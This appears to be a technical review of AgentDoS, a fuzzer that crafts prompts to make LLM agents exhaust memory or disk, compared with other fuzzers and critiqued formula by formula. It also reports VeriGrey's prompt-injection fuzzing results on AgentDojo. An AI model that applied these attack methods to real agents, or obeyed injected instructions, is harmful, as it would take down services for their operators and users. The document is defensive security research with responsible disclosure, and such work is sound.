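Most of the lifetime errors came from the limits of static analysis in Python. Luo and colleagues give the example of indirect calls, where the code does not specify which function will run. Agents depend on such calls because they look up each tool by the name the model returned and then call `run` on it. The same line can start the calculator or the downloader, depending on the model's reply, which is not in the source code.

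An analysis tool can handle such a line in two simple ways, and both cause errors. If it adds no connection to the call graph, the downloader appears to have no caller, and the chain ends before reaching the user. If it connects the line to every method called `run`, it includes the right tool but also adds routes the program may never take. Python makes the problem worse because its variables have no fixed type, so the code often doesn't show what kind of object a variable will hold.

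The missing connection, between the model's choice and the tool, is the one a directed fuzzer needs most. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a dangerous operation sits in a tool that searches documents after a permission check. The backward trace stops at that tool's search method. AgentFuzz treats the distance from any function outside the graph as infinite, so four different test prompts all got a distance score of zero, even though one had led the model to select the right tool.

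A complete graph would not fully solve this. The same agent has an ordinary document search and a web search, and prompts that select either one may be the same number of calls from the target. The document search is still the better starting point, because adding a request for a permission check might be enough to select the right tool. The similarity between the document search and the right tool is visible in their names but not in the call graph. An incomplete call chain that ends at a method with an informative name can therefore still be useful, as long as a language model interprets the chain and the fuzzer tests the result.

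### What happens without the fuzzing

Relying on the call graph to identify flaws can produce many errors, as it did with LLMSmith, which Tong Liu, Zizhuang Deng and colleagues published in 2024. LLMSmith looks for a chain of calls from a function that users can reach to one that executes code, and reports each chain as a vulnerability. When AgentFuzz's developers ran it on their own set of 20 agents, only 10 of its 342 reports were correct, a precision of 2.9%. It also missed 25 of the 35 known flaws.

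The false reports had three main causes. In some, users could not control the data that reached the dangerous function. In others, LLMSmith had matched functions by name and connected the wrong ones, or had failed to recognise a safety check that the developers had added. LLMSmith also missed nine flaws because of indirect calls, and another 16 because the dangerous functions were not on its three-entry list.

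The comparison comes from a competing tool's developers, and it covers code execution and similar flaws, not resource exhaustion. The 16 omissions don't count against static analysis itself, since a longer list might have caught them. Without them, LLMSmith found 10 of the remaining 19 flaws, a much better result. The 332 false reports are harder to excuse, because a developer who spent 15 minutes on each would need 83 hours to rule them out.

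AgentDoS borrows LLMSmith's rules for completing the call graph, and its own list of candidates is no more precise. It sends prompts to the running agent for each candidate and reports a flaw only if the agent stops responding. It confirmed 36 candidates this way, so reporting all 2,025 as flaws would have given it a precision of 1.8%.

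## Signals that can guide a fuzzer

Static analysis gives AgentDoS a list of sinks. For each sink, the fuzzer uses a feedback signal to choose which prompts to develop and which to drop. For an agent, this signal could be which code branches ran, how close the run came to a target, which tools the agent called and in what order, or how much memory or disk space it used.

### The blind spot of branch coverage

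Keeping every input that runs new code, as a coverage-guided fuzzer does, is a good way to find new behaviour, but it works badly when the harm depends on the amount of data. A small download function shows the problem:

```python
def save(url, path):
    reply = requests.get(url)
    if reply.ok:
        with open(path, "wb") as f:
            f.write(reply.content)
```

The function fetches the file at the address, checks that the request succeeded and writes the content to disk. It takes exactly the same branches for a 1 GB file as for a 1 KB file, so a fuzzer that has already tried the small file will discard the large one as a repeat, even though it takes up a million times as much space.

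Many coverage-guided fuzzers also count how often each branch runs, which helps only a little. *PerfFuzz* (Lemieux, Padhye and colleagues, 2018) explains that AFL sorts these counts into eight groups: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127 and 128–255. Suppose the code that receives the file runs a loop once every 64 KB. A 1 KB file needs one pass and a 10 MB file about 160, so AFL would keep both. A 1 GB file needs about 16,000 passes, but AFL has no group for counts that high, so the groups don't show that this file is a hundred times larger than the 10 MB one.

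*MemLock* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a flaw in Exiv2, a library that reads image metadata. Exiv2 takes a length from the image file and, without checking it, reserves that much memory. An input with a length of 10,000 follows the same branches as one with a length of 100, so AFL discards it, even though it is much closer to exhausting the memory.

The other signals also miss some behavior. For example, suppose an agent has a calculator and a downloader, and the sink is the line of code that writes the downloaded file to disk. A fuzzer sends the agent the following four prompts in order.

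| Prompt | New branches? | Calls between the run and the sink | New tool sequence? | Disk space used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work out a sum | Yes | 1 | Yes | None |
| Download a 1 KB file | Yes | 0 | Yes | 1 KB |
| Download a 1 GB file | No | 0 | No | 1 GB |
| Download a 1 KB file, then work out a sum | No | 0 | Yes | 1 KB |

Only the last column distinguishes the large download from the small one. Distance stops being useful once prompts reach the sink, because they all score zero. Under the tool-sequence signal, the final prompt earns a reward for combining two tools, even though the combination does not help fill the disk.

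Resource use does not help a fuzzer find the downloader. A prompt that asks for a sum uses no disk space, and neither does one that makes the agent search the web for a file without downloading it. The second is a much better starting point, but a fuzzer that relied on disk readings alone would rank the two equally. AgentDoS therefore combines its resource score with a functionality score, which estimates how close a prompt came to invoking the right component.

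### SlowFuzz, PerfFuzz and MemLock

Fuzzers guided by resource use existed before LLM agents. *SlowFuzz* (Petsios et al., 2017) looks for inputs that make a program unusually slow for their size. It estimates how many instructions the program executes on each input and keeps the input if the estimate is higher than for every earlier one.

The SlowFuzz paper uses quicksort as an example. Quicksort sorts a list by picking one item as a pivot and dividing the rest into smaller and larger items. If it always picks the first item, it is slowest on a list that is already in order. Sorting 8, 5, 3, 7, 9 takes 37 lines of execution. Changing the 8 to a 1 raises this to 52, so SlowFuzz keeps the new list and mutates it further. It eventually reaches a fully sorted list without any information about how quicksort works.

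On OpenBSD's quicksort, SlowFuzz achieved a 3.3-fold slowdown relative to the fastest input it had seen. The same fuzzer guided by code coverage achieved a 23.41% slowdown, or about 1.23-fold. Both figures are averages of 100 runs, each with a million rounds of mutation on 64-byte inputs. Another passage in the paper gives the coverage-guided slowdown for real-world quicksorts as at most 5%, which would make the gap larger. Petsios and colleagues suggested that similar strategies should work for flaws that fill up memory or a hard disk, but left the design of suitable signals to future research.

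However, a fuzzer that always keeps the slowest input can miss a much slower one if the route to it passes through a faster input. Lemieux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that counts words. The program stores words in a table with a fixed number of slots, and when several words share a slot, it searches them one by one. Replacing the space in "brown fox" with an underscore leaves one fewer word to process, so the program does less work in total. But "brown_fox" shares a slot with "dog", and an input with many such collisions is extremely slow to process. SlowFuzz would discard the new text because the total work fell.

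Their own tool, PerfFuzz, counts how often the program takes each branch, as well as the total. It keeps an input that sets a record for any of these counts or reaches new code, so it would keep the text with the underscore. In six-hour tests on four C libraries, PerfFuzz found inputs with total execution paths 1.9 to 24.7 times longer than SlowFuzz's, even though SlowFuzz ran more inputs in the same time.

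The separate counts may not explain the whole difference. The tools run on different fuzzing engines, and PerfFuzz makes thousands of mutants from each seed it selects while SlowFuzz makes one. Lemieux and colleagues acknowledge that they did not map the dead ends in the programs they tested, so their explanation rests on examples like the word counter.

MemLock applies the same approach to memory. It measures how much heap memory the program allocates and how deeply its function calls are nested, since endless nesting exhausts the stack, a separate area of memory. It keeps an input that consumes more memory than earlier ones or reaches a new branch. On 14 real programs, it found 17.9% more vulnerabilities than the best of six other fuzzers, including PerfFuzz.

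MemLock's inputs also typically used about 150 times as much memory as the other tools' inputs, in contrast with the 17.9% figure. Much of the extra consumption evidently came from inputs that exposed flaws other tools could also find, or no flaw at all, so high readings from a resource-guided fuzzer don't necessarily mean that it has found many new flaws.

PerfFuzz ran the word counter more than 6,000 times per second, so it could afford far more useless mutations than an agent fuzzer can.

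Fu (2024) argues that MemLock and similar fuzzers account for only part of a program's memory behaviour, because flaws can also depend on how often and in what order the program allocates and frees memory. *Programmable Property-Based Testing* (2026) describes a testing library whose users can write their own feedback function without modifying the library. The paper cites SlowFuzz, PerfFuzz and a database tester that looks for varied query plans as examples of such functions.

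AgentDoS applied memory and disk feedback to agent fuzzing in 2026. *OTora*, from the same year, also concerns denial of service in agents but targets time and model use instead. It searches for inputs that make an agent reason for longer or call more tools than the task needs while still completing the task correctly. Such inputs could severely affect an agent without making it store any extra data.

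### Sequences of tool calls

Zhang and colleagues designed VeriGrey around tool sequences because they consider branch coverage a poor measure of what an agent does. A new branch in an ordinary program usually means new behaviour, but an agent's behaviour depends mostly on the model's output, and the surrounding code may run much the same way whatever that output is.

Branch coverage can miss differences in the order of an agent's calls. An agent that reads a private file and then opens a web page may be leaking data, while one that does the reverse probably isn't, and the two runs can cover the same branches. The paper instead gives the example of an agent that reads a file in one run and writes to it in another, and says that both runs execute the same code. This is only partly convincing, since the functions for reading and writing presumably have branches of their own.

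VeriGrey wraps each tool in code that logs the tool's name and arguments before the tool runs. If a prompt produces a new sequence of tools, VeriGrey keeps the prompt as a seed. It makes one extra mutant of the seed for a new tool, one for a new transition between two tools and one for a new sequence.

The fuzzer looks for flaws that allow indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Zhang and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, messaging, travel booking and banking. For each method and model, they ran 97 campaigns, one per user task, with up to 100 agent runs each. The score is the share of the attacker's goals that the agent carried out at least once.

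| Model behind the agent | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 |

Tool feedback accounts for only part of these gains, because the baseline also lacks VeriGrey's new method of rewriting the hidden instructions. The researchers wrote this baseline themselves because the code of an existing tool was unavailable. Removing only the feedback lowered the score on GPT-4.1 by 11.1 points, from 70.7% to 59.6%, while removing only the rewriting method lowered it by about 26 points. The researchers did not repeat either test on the other two models, where the total gain was much smaller.

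The feedback mattered most for difficult goals. Without it, the success rate fell from 43.3% to 21.6% on the hardest group and by 9 points on the easy group. Hard goals generally take more steps, so a prompt that gets the agent through some of those steps is a useful starting point even if the attack fails.

It is less clear how the feedback helps. VeriGrey uses tool sequences to choose seeds and also shows them to the language model that rewrites the prompt, so that the model can work out what went wrong. The test without feedback does not separate these two uses. If the second accounts for most of the benefit, a tester could get that benefit by showing the model a log of each failed attempt, without ranking seeds.

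Tool sequences would be of limited use for finding resource exhaustion. They could lead a fuzzer to repeat calls within one exchange, because two downloads in a row make a different sequence from one. But if a user downloads the same file in 34 separate sessions, every session produces the same one-call sequence with the same web address, including the one that fills the disk.

### The case for resource feedback

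The argument for guiding an agent fuzzer by memory and disk use depends on three premises:

1. A prompt that uses more of a resource is closer to exhausting it.
2. The prompt caused the change that the fuzzer measured.
3. The fuzzer can use the measurement to write a more demanding prompt.

Any of these assumptions can be wrong, but if they all hold, developing the prompts with the highest readings should lead to a failure sooner than picking prompts at random.

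#### Capped use

A fuzzer that always follows the highest resource reading can spend its time on a tool that is unable to exhaust the server. Suppose a server has 4 GB of memory and one of the agent's tools never takes more than 1 GB, which it releases after each exchange. Another tool has no limit, but the first prompt to reach it uses only 50 MB. The fuzzer would favor the capped tool because its reading is 20 times higher, although only the other tool can use up the server's memory.

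AgentDoS reduces this risk by testing one sink at a time and dropping sinks with an explicit size check. It also lowers a prompt's score each time it selects that prompt, so it eventually selects others instead of one stuck at a limit. But indirect limits, such as a timeout or the length of text a model can accept, are harder to recognise in the code. The trend in resource use from one prompt to the next may be more informative than the level. For example, successive readings of 50, 200 and 800 MB are more promising than three readings of 1 GB.

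The premise also depends on measuring the right quantity, which varies with how long the data lasts. AgentDoS measures peak use for short-lived resources and what remains afterwards for the other two kinds.

#### Background noise

Unreliable measurements can make a fuzzer much less effective. In one version of the quicksort experiment, Petsios and colleagues replaced SlowFuzz's instruction count with the processor time each input took. The slowdown never exceeded 23%, which was no better than with coverage guidance. They attribute this to noise from the rest of the system. An ordinary input that happens to run slowly enters the seed pool and sets a record that better inputs then have to beat.

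AgentDoS measures resource use across the whole server that runs the agent, so its readings can include logs, caches and the work of other components. On a server with 4 GB of memory, a cache that grows by 40 MB during a test raises the reading by one percentage point, as much as a prompt that stores 40 MB. *SoK* (2026), a survey of hardware fuzzing, describes a similar problem with chips. Detailed signals from individual circuit elements may guide a fuzzer well on an isolated component, but on a whole processor they can become noisy or take a lot of computation to collect.

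Averaging several runs of each prompt would reduce noise in the feedback, including noise from variation in the model's tool calls. However, running each prompt three times would cut the number of prompts AgentDoS can try per sink from about 120 to 40.

Noise matters less when the effect is large. A prompt that uses 1 GB stands out against fluctuations of 40 MB, so background activity interferes mainly early in the search, when readings are small. Disk readings should be steadier than memory readings on a test server where little besides the agent writes files.

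#### Sudden failure

Resource readings can guide a fuzzer only if some of them fall between normal use and failure. The MemLock paper gives an example where this works, using a program that has 10,000 bytes of available memory. The fuzzer finds inputs that request 100, 150 and 250 bytes, keeps each as a seed and eventually reaches 11,000. If use stays flat until one particular change makes it jump, the readings can't guide the fuzzer toward that change.

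When SlowFuzz tested the decompression program bzip2, decompressing each 250-byte input took about 0.0006 seconds throughout the first hour. Within the next six minutes, a mutation switched on an obsolete feature of the file format and the time jumped to 0.10 seconds. It later reached about 0.2 seconds, a slowdown of roughly 300-fold. Coverage guidance never achieved a slowdown above 23.7% on bzip2, so small differences in resource use during the apparently flat first hour may still have helped SlowFuzz.

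An agent fuzzer cannot wait long for resource use to grow. AgentDoS stops testing a sink if resource use grows by less than 20 MB over three minutes, which allows only 18 prompts at ten seconds each. This saves time on the many harmless sinks, but it could also end the search before a prompt includes the right file type or option.

A sudden failure can also be easy to find. When a language model is told it is testing a downloader, its first prompt can request a huge file. If the server then stops responding, the fuzzer has found the flaw without any feedback.

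Between these extremes, the rewriting model still has to infer what caused a reading. A rise of 200 MB might come from a larger file, a second file or a parser that expands the text it reads. SlowFuzz did not need to identify the cause because it tried a million mutations and kept whatever worked. AgentDoS has around a hundred prompts per sink, so it depends on the model's inference. For example, if one file used 100 MB and two files used 200 MB, the model has to infer that memory use grows with the number of files and write a prompt that requests forty.

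Even so, the feedback only has to save a little search effort to be worthwhile. According to *SoK*, guidance is beneficial only if the effort it saves makes up for its overhead, and reading a memory counter takes almost no time compared with a ten-second test. The survey also describes a hardware test in which constrained random generation covered the easy targets faster, while fuzzing reached harder ones that the random method missed in the time available. Together with VeriGrey's results on hard goals, this suggests looking for a benefit in agents at the sinks that a well-written first prompt reaches but does not overload.

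## How AgentDoS scores, rewrites and judges prompts

For each candidate sink, AgentDoS repeats a cycle of running, scoring and rewriting prompts until the agent stops responding or the fuzzer gives up.

Luo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 in both the fuzzer and the agents they tested. This probably helped, because a model is likely to interpret a tool's description the same way when writing a prompt as when choosing a tool. Prompts for an agent that runs on a different model might need more rewriting.

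### From system prompt to first test prompt

The system prompt is hard to extract from the source code because many agents assemble it just before they call the model. In Langflow, for example, the agent's role and the descriptions of its components are in separate modules. AgentDoS captures the assembled prompt while the agent is running. It wraps the model-calling function in code that records its inputs, sends the agent the message "hi", and copies the system message from the recording. It does this once per agent, on the assumption that the system prompt doesn't depend on the user's message.

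That assumption fails for an agent that selects a few relevant tools for each request, because a greeting needs none of them. Some agents also send their tool definitions in a separate field, as OpenAI's function-calling guide describes, and the provider adds them to the system message later. AgentDoS extracts only the system message, so for these agents it might have little information beyond the call chain. Recording the tools field as well should be easy.

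The model then receives the call chain, the system prompt, and instructions to infer what the component does and write a matching request. The instructions include one example, in which a call chain starting at a calculator leads to a request for the value of 3 × (4 + 5). They don't call for a demanding task, so the first prompt for a downloader will probably fetch an ordinary file, and any heavy resource use has to come from rewriting the prompt.

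### The loop in pseudocode

```
capture the system prompt                      # once per agent

for each candidate sink:
    write seed prompts from the call chain and system prompt
    run and score them, and put them in the pool

    repeat for up to 20 minutes:
        give up if the sink has not run for 3 minutes,
            or if resource use has grown by less than 20 MB in 3 minutes

        seed = the prompt in the pool with the highest score S
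        add 1 to the seed's selection count N

        if the seed reached the sink:
            new = exploiter(seed)              # make the task more demanding
        else:
            new = explorer(seed)               # aim at the right component

        if the data is long-lived:
            send new in the current session
        else:
            send new in a fresh session

        if the agent stops responding while the sink is running:
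            report a flaw and go to the next sink

        score new and add it to the pool
```

### Three formulas

The functionality score F adds a distance term to a language model's marks:

F = x^(−k) + L

- x is the shortest distance in the program's control-flow graph from any code that ran to the sink.
- k determines how quickly the first term shrinks with distance. AgentDoS sets it to 1, so the term is 1/x.
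- L is the sum of three marks from a language model, for the prompt's clarity, its conciseness and its relevance to the target component.

The model receives the prompt, a record of what the agent executed, the call chain and the system prompt before it gives its marks. The paper's text gives each mark a range of 0 to 5, but the printed instructions to the model use 1 to 5, which would put L between 3 and 15.

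The resource score R is the share of the server's memory or disk that the prompt consumed, in percentage points:

- R = 100 × (peak − initial) / total, for short-lived resources
- R = 100 × (after − initial) / total, for long-lived and full-lifecycle resources

Here "initial" is the amount in use before the prompt, "peak" is the highest amount in use during the run, "after" is the amount in use after the run, and "total" is the server's capacity. AgentDoS measures memory if the sink stores data in memory and disk space if it writes to disk.

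The selection score S combines the two and subtracts N, the number of times AgentDoS has already selected the prompt:

S = αF + βR − N

Both weights, α and β, are 0.5. Luo and colleagues chose the values of α, β and k after trying AgentDoS on some agents in their benchmark, and they say all three can be tuned.

Suppose the pool contains two prompts. Prompt A is well written but uses almost no resources, while prompt B gets a lower score from the model and uses 30% of the server's memory.

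| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance x | 2 | 1 |
| Model's marks L | 13 | 9 |
| Functionality score F | 0.5 + 13 = 13.5 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Resource score R | 1 | 30 |
| Earlier selections N | 0 | 2 |
| Selection score S | 6.75 + 0.5 − 0 = 7.25 | 5 + 15 − 2 = 18 |

AgentDoS selects B. If no other prompts joined the pool, it would select B eleven times in a row before the penalty brought B's score below A's.

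### What the scales imply

The three components of S have very different ranges. Distance adds at most half a point, because 1/x is at most 1 for any prompt that stops short of the sink. The model's marks can change S by up to six points, and resource use can add up to 50. On a server with 4 GB of memory, using 40 MB adds as much to S as the maximum distance term, and using 480 MB adds as much as going from the worst possible marks to the best.

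This scoring suits flaws that a single prompt can trigger, since a prompt that uses a lot of resources quickly ranks highest. It works less well for flaws where data accumulates over many prompts. A prompt that leaves 100 MB on a 10 GB disk gains only half a point, although a hundred like it would fill the disk. For these flaws, AgentDoS relies mostly on the model's marks to choose which prompt to develop.

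Two of the three marks, clarity and conciseness, are unrelated to the target. A short, clear request for the wrong tool could get 5 for clarity, 5 for conciseness and 1 for relevance, so L is 11. A clumsy request that gets within two steps of the sink might get 3, 2 and 5, and its functionality score would be only 10.5 even with the distance term included. The conciseness mark could also penalize a prompt for listing forty files, though the test may require that list. Scoring only relevance, from 0 to 15, would avoid these problems and keep the same scale.

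The low weight on distance is easier to defend. Python's indirect calls can leave connections missing from an agent's call graph, and *SeedSmith* (2026) describes distance as an unreliable guide when that happens. Giving a faulty distance ten times the weight could make a fuzzer perform worse.

AgentDoS also counts resource use whether or not the sink ran. Prompt B has a distance of 1, so if a distance of 0 means reaching the sink, B stopped one step short and something else used the 1.2 GB. AgentDoS would still rank B above A. Giving resource points only to prompts that reach the sink would prevent this.

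The score also depends on the server's memory capacity, which is easy to misread inside a container. Luo and colleagues ran the agents in Docker containers, which limit how much of the host machine's memory a program can use. The bug report *'free' shows system memory statistics when execute inside of docker container* describes a standard Linux command that reports the whole host's memory even when run in a container limited to 4 GB. If AgentDoS made the same mistake in such a container on a host with 256 GB, a prompt that used 1 GB would get a resource score of 0.4 instead of 25. The paper does not specify how AgentDoS reads the total, so a reimplementation should take the limit from the container's own settings.

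### The missing value at the sink

When a prompt reaches the sink, x is 0 and 1/0 is undefined, so the functionality score has no value for the prompts closest to success. Python raises an error when dividing by zero, so the program must handle this case, but Luo and colleagues do not explain how. The code would show this, but they release the prototype only to researchers who apply for access and pass a review.

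Several plausible fixes would have different effects. If AgentDoS counts the sink itself as distance 1 and the step before it as distance 2, the last step adds 0.25 to S. If it rounds a distance of 0 up to 1, the last step adds nothing. In both cases, a well-written prompt that never reaches the sink could outrank a plain one that does, at least while resource use is low. A large fixed bonus for reaching the sink would avoid that.

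*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula without this gap. Its fuzzer, TrustProbe, searches for ways that skills (installable packages of instructions and code) can make an agent do harm. The distance score is 10 × (1 + d)^(−k), where d is the number of calls between the run and the sink. With k = 1, a run gets 10 points at the sink, 5 points one call away and 3.3 points two calls away. A language model also gives the test up to 10 points, so reaching the sink counts as much as a perfect score from the model.

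TrustProbe also penalizes repetition more broadly. AgentDoS counts only how often it has selected a particular prompt, so a rewritten version presumably starts again with N = 0. Twenty slight variations on B could each inherit its high resource score but none of its penalty. Like AgentFuzz, TrustProbe also counts how often it has selected the call path, which lowers the scores of all the variations.

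### The explorer and the exploiter

AgentDoS has two rewriters, the explorer and the exploiter, both of which are instructions to a language model. It uses the explorer if the selected prompt did not reach the sink and the exploiter if it did.

The explorer tries to get the agent to invoke the right component. Suppose an agent has one tool that summarises web pages and another that saves them, and the sink is in the second. The prompt "what does this page say?" would start the summariser. From the execution record, the explorer can identify which words led to the wrong choice and change the prompt to "keep a copy of this page". Its input also includes the call chain, the system prompt, the earlier versions of the prompt with their functionality scores, and an instruction not to repeat earlier mistakes.

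The exploiter tries to make the task more demanding. It receives the code around the sink, the earlier prompts and their resource scores, and looks for what the most demanding prompts had in common. Luo and colleagues do not list the execution record among its inputs. Without it, the exploiter may have trouble telling, for example, whether a low score came from a tool that rejected a large file or one that fetched a small file.

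Both rewriters build on Reflexion, a technique in which a model reads a record of its previous attempts before trying again. AgentDoS keeps a separate record for each seed, containing the rewritten prompts, the model's reasoning, what the agent executed and the scores. This keeps each record short and relevant, but what the model learns from one seed may not be available for another. For example, if it learns from one seed that a tool accepts only addresses ending in ".html", it may have to discover this again when it works on a different seed for the same sink.

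A prompt cannot make a downloader store much data unless there is something large to download. Luo and colleagues therefore prepared test files by hand and hosted them on their own server, and the exploiter can include their addresses in its prompts. Some files are larger than the test server's disk, some contain deeply nested structures that are hard to parse, and others are smaller and intended to add up over many requests.

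An oversized file may bring down an agent with an unlimited downloader at once, even without resource feedback. The files also come from a local server, which is probably faster than the public internet, so a download tool with a time limit could store much more in the test than it would for a remote attacker with a slow connection.

### Sessions and leftover data

AgentDoS keeps one session open when it tests long-lived data, so earlier prompts affect later ones. The agent may send the earlier conversation back to its model, so the response to the tenth prompt can depend on the previous nine. A prompt that worked late in a session might fail at the start of a new one, so it makes sense for AgentDoS to report the whole sequence of prompts.

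One passage in the paper has AgentDoS take the "after" reading once a chat session has finished, but the definition under the formula has it do so once the prompt has run. Only the second can be right for long-lived data, because the agent releases that data when the session ends, so a later reading would always give a resource score close to zero.

### Memory that Python has freed but kept

Even when taken at the right moment, the "after" reading can be too high. Python may keep a freed object's memory for later use, and the operating system still counts that memory as in use. Made of Bugs' *Three kinds of memory leaks* shows this with a program that creates about 200,000 buffers of 1 KB each and then discards every other one. Python's own count of memory in use fell by about half, but the operating system's figure, which had risen by 232 MB when the program created the buffers, did not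 fall.

On a server with 4 GB, a prompt with this effect would get a resource score of 100 × 232 / 4,000 = 5.8, although the agent is holding only about 116 MB, which would score 2.9. If AgentDoS sent the same prompt again, the new buffers would first fill the gaps left by the old ones, so memory use would rise by only about 116 MB and the second reading would be roughly correct. If the agent had kept only a few scattered objects, the second reading would be close to zero.

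Repeating a prompt is therefore a good test of whether the agent is accumulating data. The developer of psutil, the library that AgentDoS uses to measure resource consumption, recommends the same approach for finding memory leaks. In the example on the project's site, a faulty function runs 200 times in the first round and 1,100 times in the tenth, and memory grows by about 1,940 bytes per call in every round. Steady growth like this indicates a leak, while a single jump may only be memory that Python has kept for reuse.

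An agent that runs as several processes needs more repetitions. Made of Bugs describes a server with ten workers that normally use 500 MB each. If a large request temporarily needs another 1 GB and the worker never releases it, total use climbs from 5 GB to 15 GB as such requests reach each worker. The growth looks like a leak, but it stops once every worker has handled a large request.

The size of the error depends on what the agent stores. According to *Ram memory not freed after executing python script on ubuntu system (rmlibre)* (Holzer, 2020), the memory allocator on a typical Linux system returns blocks larger than 128 KB to the operating system, but usually keeps those between 512 bytes and 128 KB. Python handles smaller blocks itself and returns them only when a whole group is empty. The memory reading should therefore drop when the agent frees a downloaded file held in one large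 block, but may not drop when it frees a parsed web page made of many small objects.

Testers could run Python's garbage collector and have the allocator release unused memory before each "after" reading. The psutil developer warns that modern allocators rarely release memory on request. But in the 2026 forum thread *Using `malloc_trim` to help with memory management*, a user describes a service whose memory use stayed high after large jobs and fell to its earlier level once the team added both calls. The Python version can also matter, since Python's developers withdrew the new garbage collector in version 3.14 after users reported significant memory pressure, as they explain in *Reverting the incremental GC in Python 3.14 and 3.15*.

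The effect on the published results is probably small. Only the five long-lived flaws depended on leftover memory, since all the full-lifecycle flaws involve disk space. An inflated reading could have led AgentDoS to spend time on the wrong prompts, but it could not by itself produce a false report because the verdict does not use the resource score.

### The verdict

AgentDoS reports a flaw if the agent stops responding while the sink is running. It continuously monitors the agent's web interface and inserts code at each sink to record when the operation runs. Requiring the sink to be running excludes many unrelated failures. For example, the agent may stop responding during an outage at the model provider, but it will be waiting for the model then, not writing a file.

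A slow operation could still cause a false alarm. Some web servers handle all their users in a single thread, so one long download blocks everyone else until it finishes. The agent would then stop responding while the sink was running, which satisfies the rule, even with plenty of memory and disk space left. This blocking is a weakness, but limiting file sizes or deleting old data may not fix it. The paper does not state how long the agent must go without responding before AgentDoS counts it as unresponsive, and a short limit would make false alarms more likely.

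The rule can also identify the wrong line of code. The page loader described earlier fetches a page and then adds it to a list. AgentDoS counts both operations as sinks, and memory might run out during either one. A developer would find this problem quickly because the lines are next to each other, but in a busy agent the sink running when memory runs out may have little to do with the shortage.

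The rule may miss some real failures. When a disk is full, Python raises an error, and a well-written agent may catch it and report the failed save to the user. Its web interface keeps working, although no user can save anything. AgentDoS did find 20 flaws that fill the disk, so either those agents stopped responding or AgentDoS counts failed requests as a lack of response. The rule may also miss a memory failure if the operating system kills the process and the server restarts it within seconds.

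In TrustProbe, Wang and colleagues use a stricter rule and count a vulnerability only if two checks succeed. The first places a unique marker in each test skill and confirms that the marker reached the dangerous operation along the expected path. The second requires separate evidence of harm, such as a changed test file.

A similar rule for resource exhaustion would require both that the agent stop responding for a stated time and that memory or disk use be close to its limit. The tester would then repeat the test on a clean server. The memory or disk reading would rule out blocked threads, and the repeat would rule out failures caused by data left over from an earlier test. The tester could also report a full disk even if the agent continued to answer. AgentDoS already has the necessary measurements, so the repeated runs would be most of the extra work. Luo and colleagues relied on manual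 review for this second check.

### When AgentDoS gives up

Besides the 20-minute limit, AgentDoS has the two three-minute rules shown in the pseudocode. The growth rule uses the increase within each chat for short-lived data and the cumulative increase for the other two lifetimes.

The early stops save a lot of time. Testing all 2,025 candidate sinks for the full 20 minutes each would take 675 hours, but AgentDoS used 119 CPU hours. If CPU hours are close to elapsed time, the average is about three and a half minutes per sink, which suggests that most tests ended soon after the three-minute rules first applied.

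AgentDoS can miss flaws that build up slowly because of its 20-minute limit. At ten seconds per prompt, it can send 120 prompts, so each one must leave an average of 83 MB behind to fill a 10 GB disk. An agent that keeps 40 MB from every exchange easily passes the growth test, but after 20 minutes it has used only 4.8 GB, and AgentDoS moves on without reporting anything. An attacker who continued at the same rate would fill the disk about 22 minutes later. Testing the agent with a 2 GB disk would expose the flaw in just over eight minutes.

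## What AgentDoS found and what it probably missed

Luo and colleagues chose the agents by popularity. They searched GitHub for terms such as "LLM Agent" and "Autonomous Agents", sorted the results by stars, and kept projects that ran as web services and that developers were still maintaining in 2025. The 20 agents range from AutoGPT, with 176,000 stars, to Taskweaver, with 5,800. Their codebases range from about 6,000 to 150,000 lines. The results therefore describe well-known open-source projects, and an agent that a company built for its own staff could be better or worse.

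Each agent ran in its default configuration with GPT-4.1 as its model, on the minimal server described earlier (4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space unless the agent's documentation set another minimum). AgentDoS ran on a separate machine, so its own memory use did not affect the readings. Because the tests covered only default configurations, AgentDoS could not trigger tools that operators have to switch on.

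The small servers hardly matter for some flaws. The test files included ten of about 30 GB each. If a tool loads a whole file into memory, one of these will crash both a 4 GB server and a 16 GB one. Server size matters more for the hundred files of about 100 MB each, which together are just enough to fill a 10 GB disk.

Luo and colleagues report one count for each agent and no repeated runs. A model's output can vary slightly even at temperature zero, so a second campaign might well find a somewhat different set of flaws.

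### Where the 36 flaws are

AgentDoS reported 36 flaws in 16 of the 20 agents, and the researchers confirmed all of them by hand. Twenty of the flaws exhaust the disk and 16 exhaust memory. Five projects account for 23 of the 36: AutoGPT has seven, AgentScope six, Langflow four, and GPT-Researcher and SuperAGI three each. AgentDoS found no flaws in Quivr, Owl, Bisheng or Taskweaver.

Having no false reports among 36 is a good result, though it is compatible with a long-run false-alarm rate of up to about 8%.

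The flaws are much denser among some kinds of stored data than others:

| Lifetime of the data | Candidate sites | Flaws | Flaws per 100 sites | Reading time per flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-lived | 1,566 | 17 | 1.1 | 23 hours |
| Long-lived | 286 | 5 | 1.7 | 14 hours |
| Full-lifecycle | 173 | 14 | 8.1 | 3 hours |

The last column assumes that a reviewer spends 15 minutes on the code around each site and recognises every flaw that AgentDoS found there. This assumption is optimistic, but it doesn't affect the ratio between the rows.

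A developer with little time should start with the sites where the agent keeps data it never deletes. The average agent has about nine, which one person could read in a little over two hours without a fuzzer. In some agents, a large share of these sites were flaws: three of four in SuperAGI, four of nine in AgentScope, and the only one in DeerFlow. But only one of 40 was a flaw in DB-GPT and none of 27 in Bisheng, so a missing deletion is a reason to look more closely, not proof of a flaw.

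All six short-lived disk flaws are in AutoGPT. In the other affected agents, every disk flaw involves files that the agent never deletes. The 11 short-lived memory flaws are harder to narrow down because they are spread over eight agents.

### Disclosure and fixes

Luo and colleagues reported all the flaws to the developers. Some fixes were unfinished when they submitted the paper, so they masked the CVE numbers and left out identifying details. Fifteen of the flaws had CVE identifiers when the paper appeared: seven in AutoGPT, five in AgentScope and three in SuperAGI. The paper lists the other 21 as awaiting assignment. The identifiers therefore independently support the findings in those three projects, but aren't evidence for or against the findings in the other 13.

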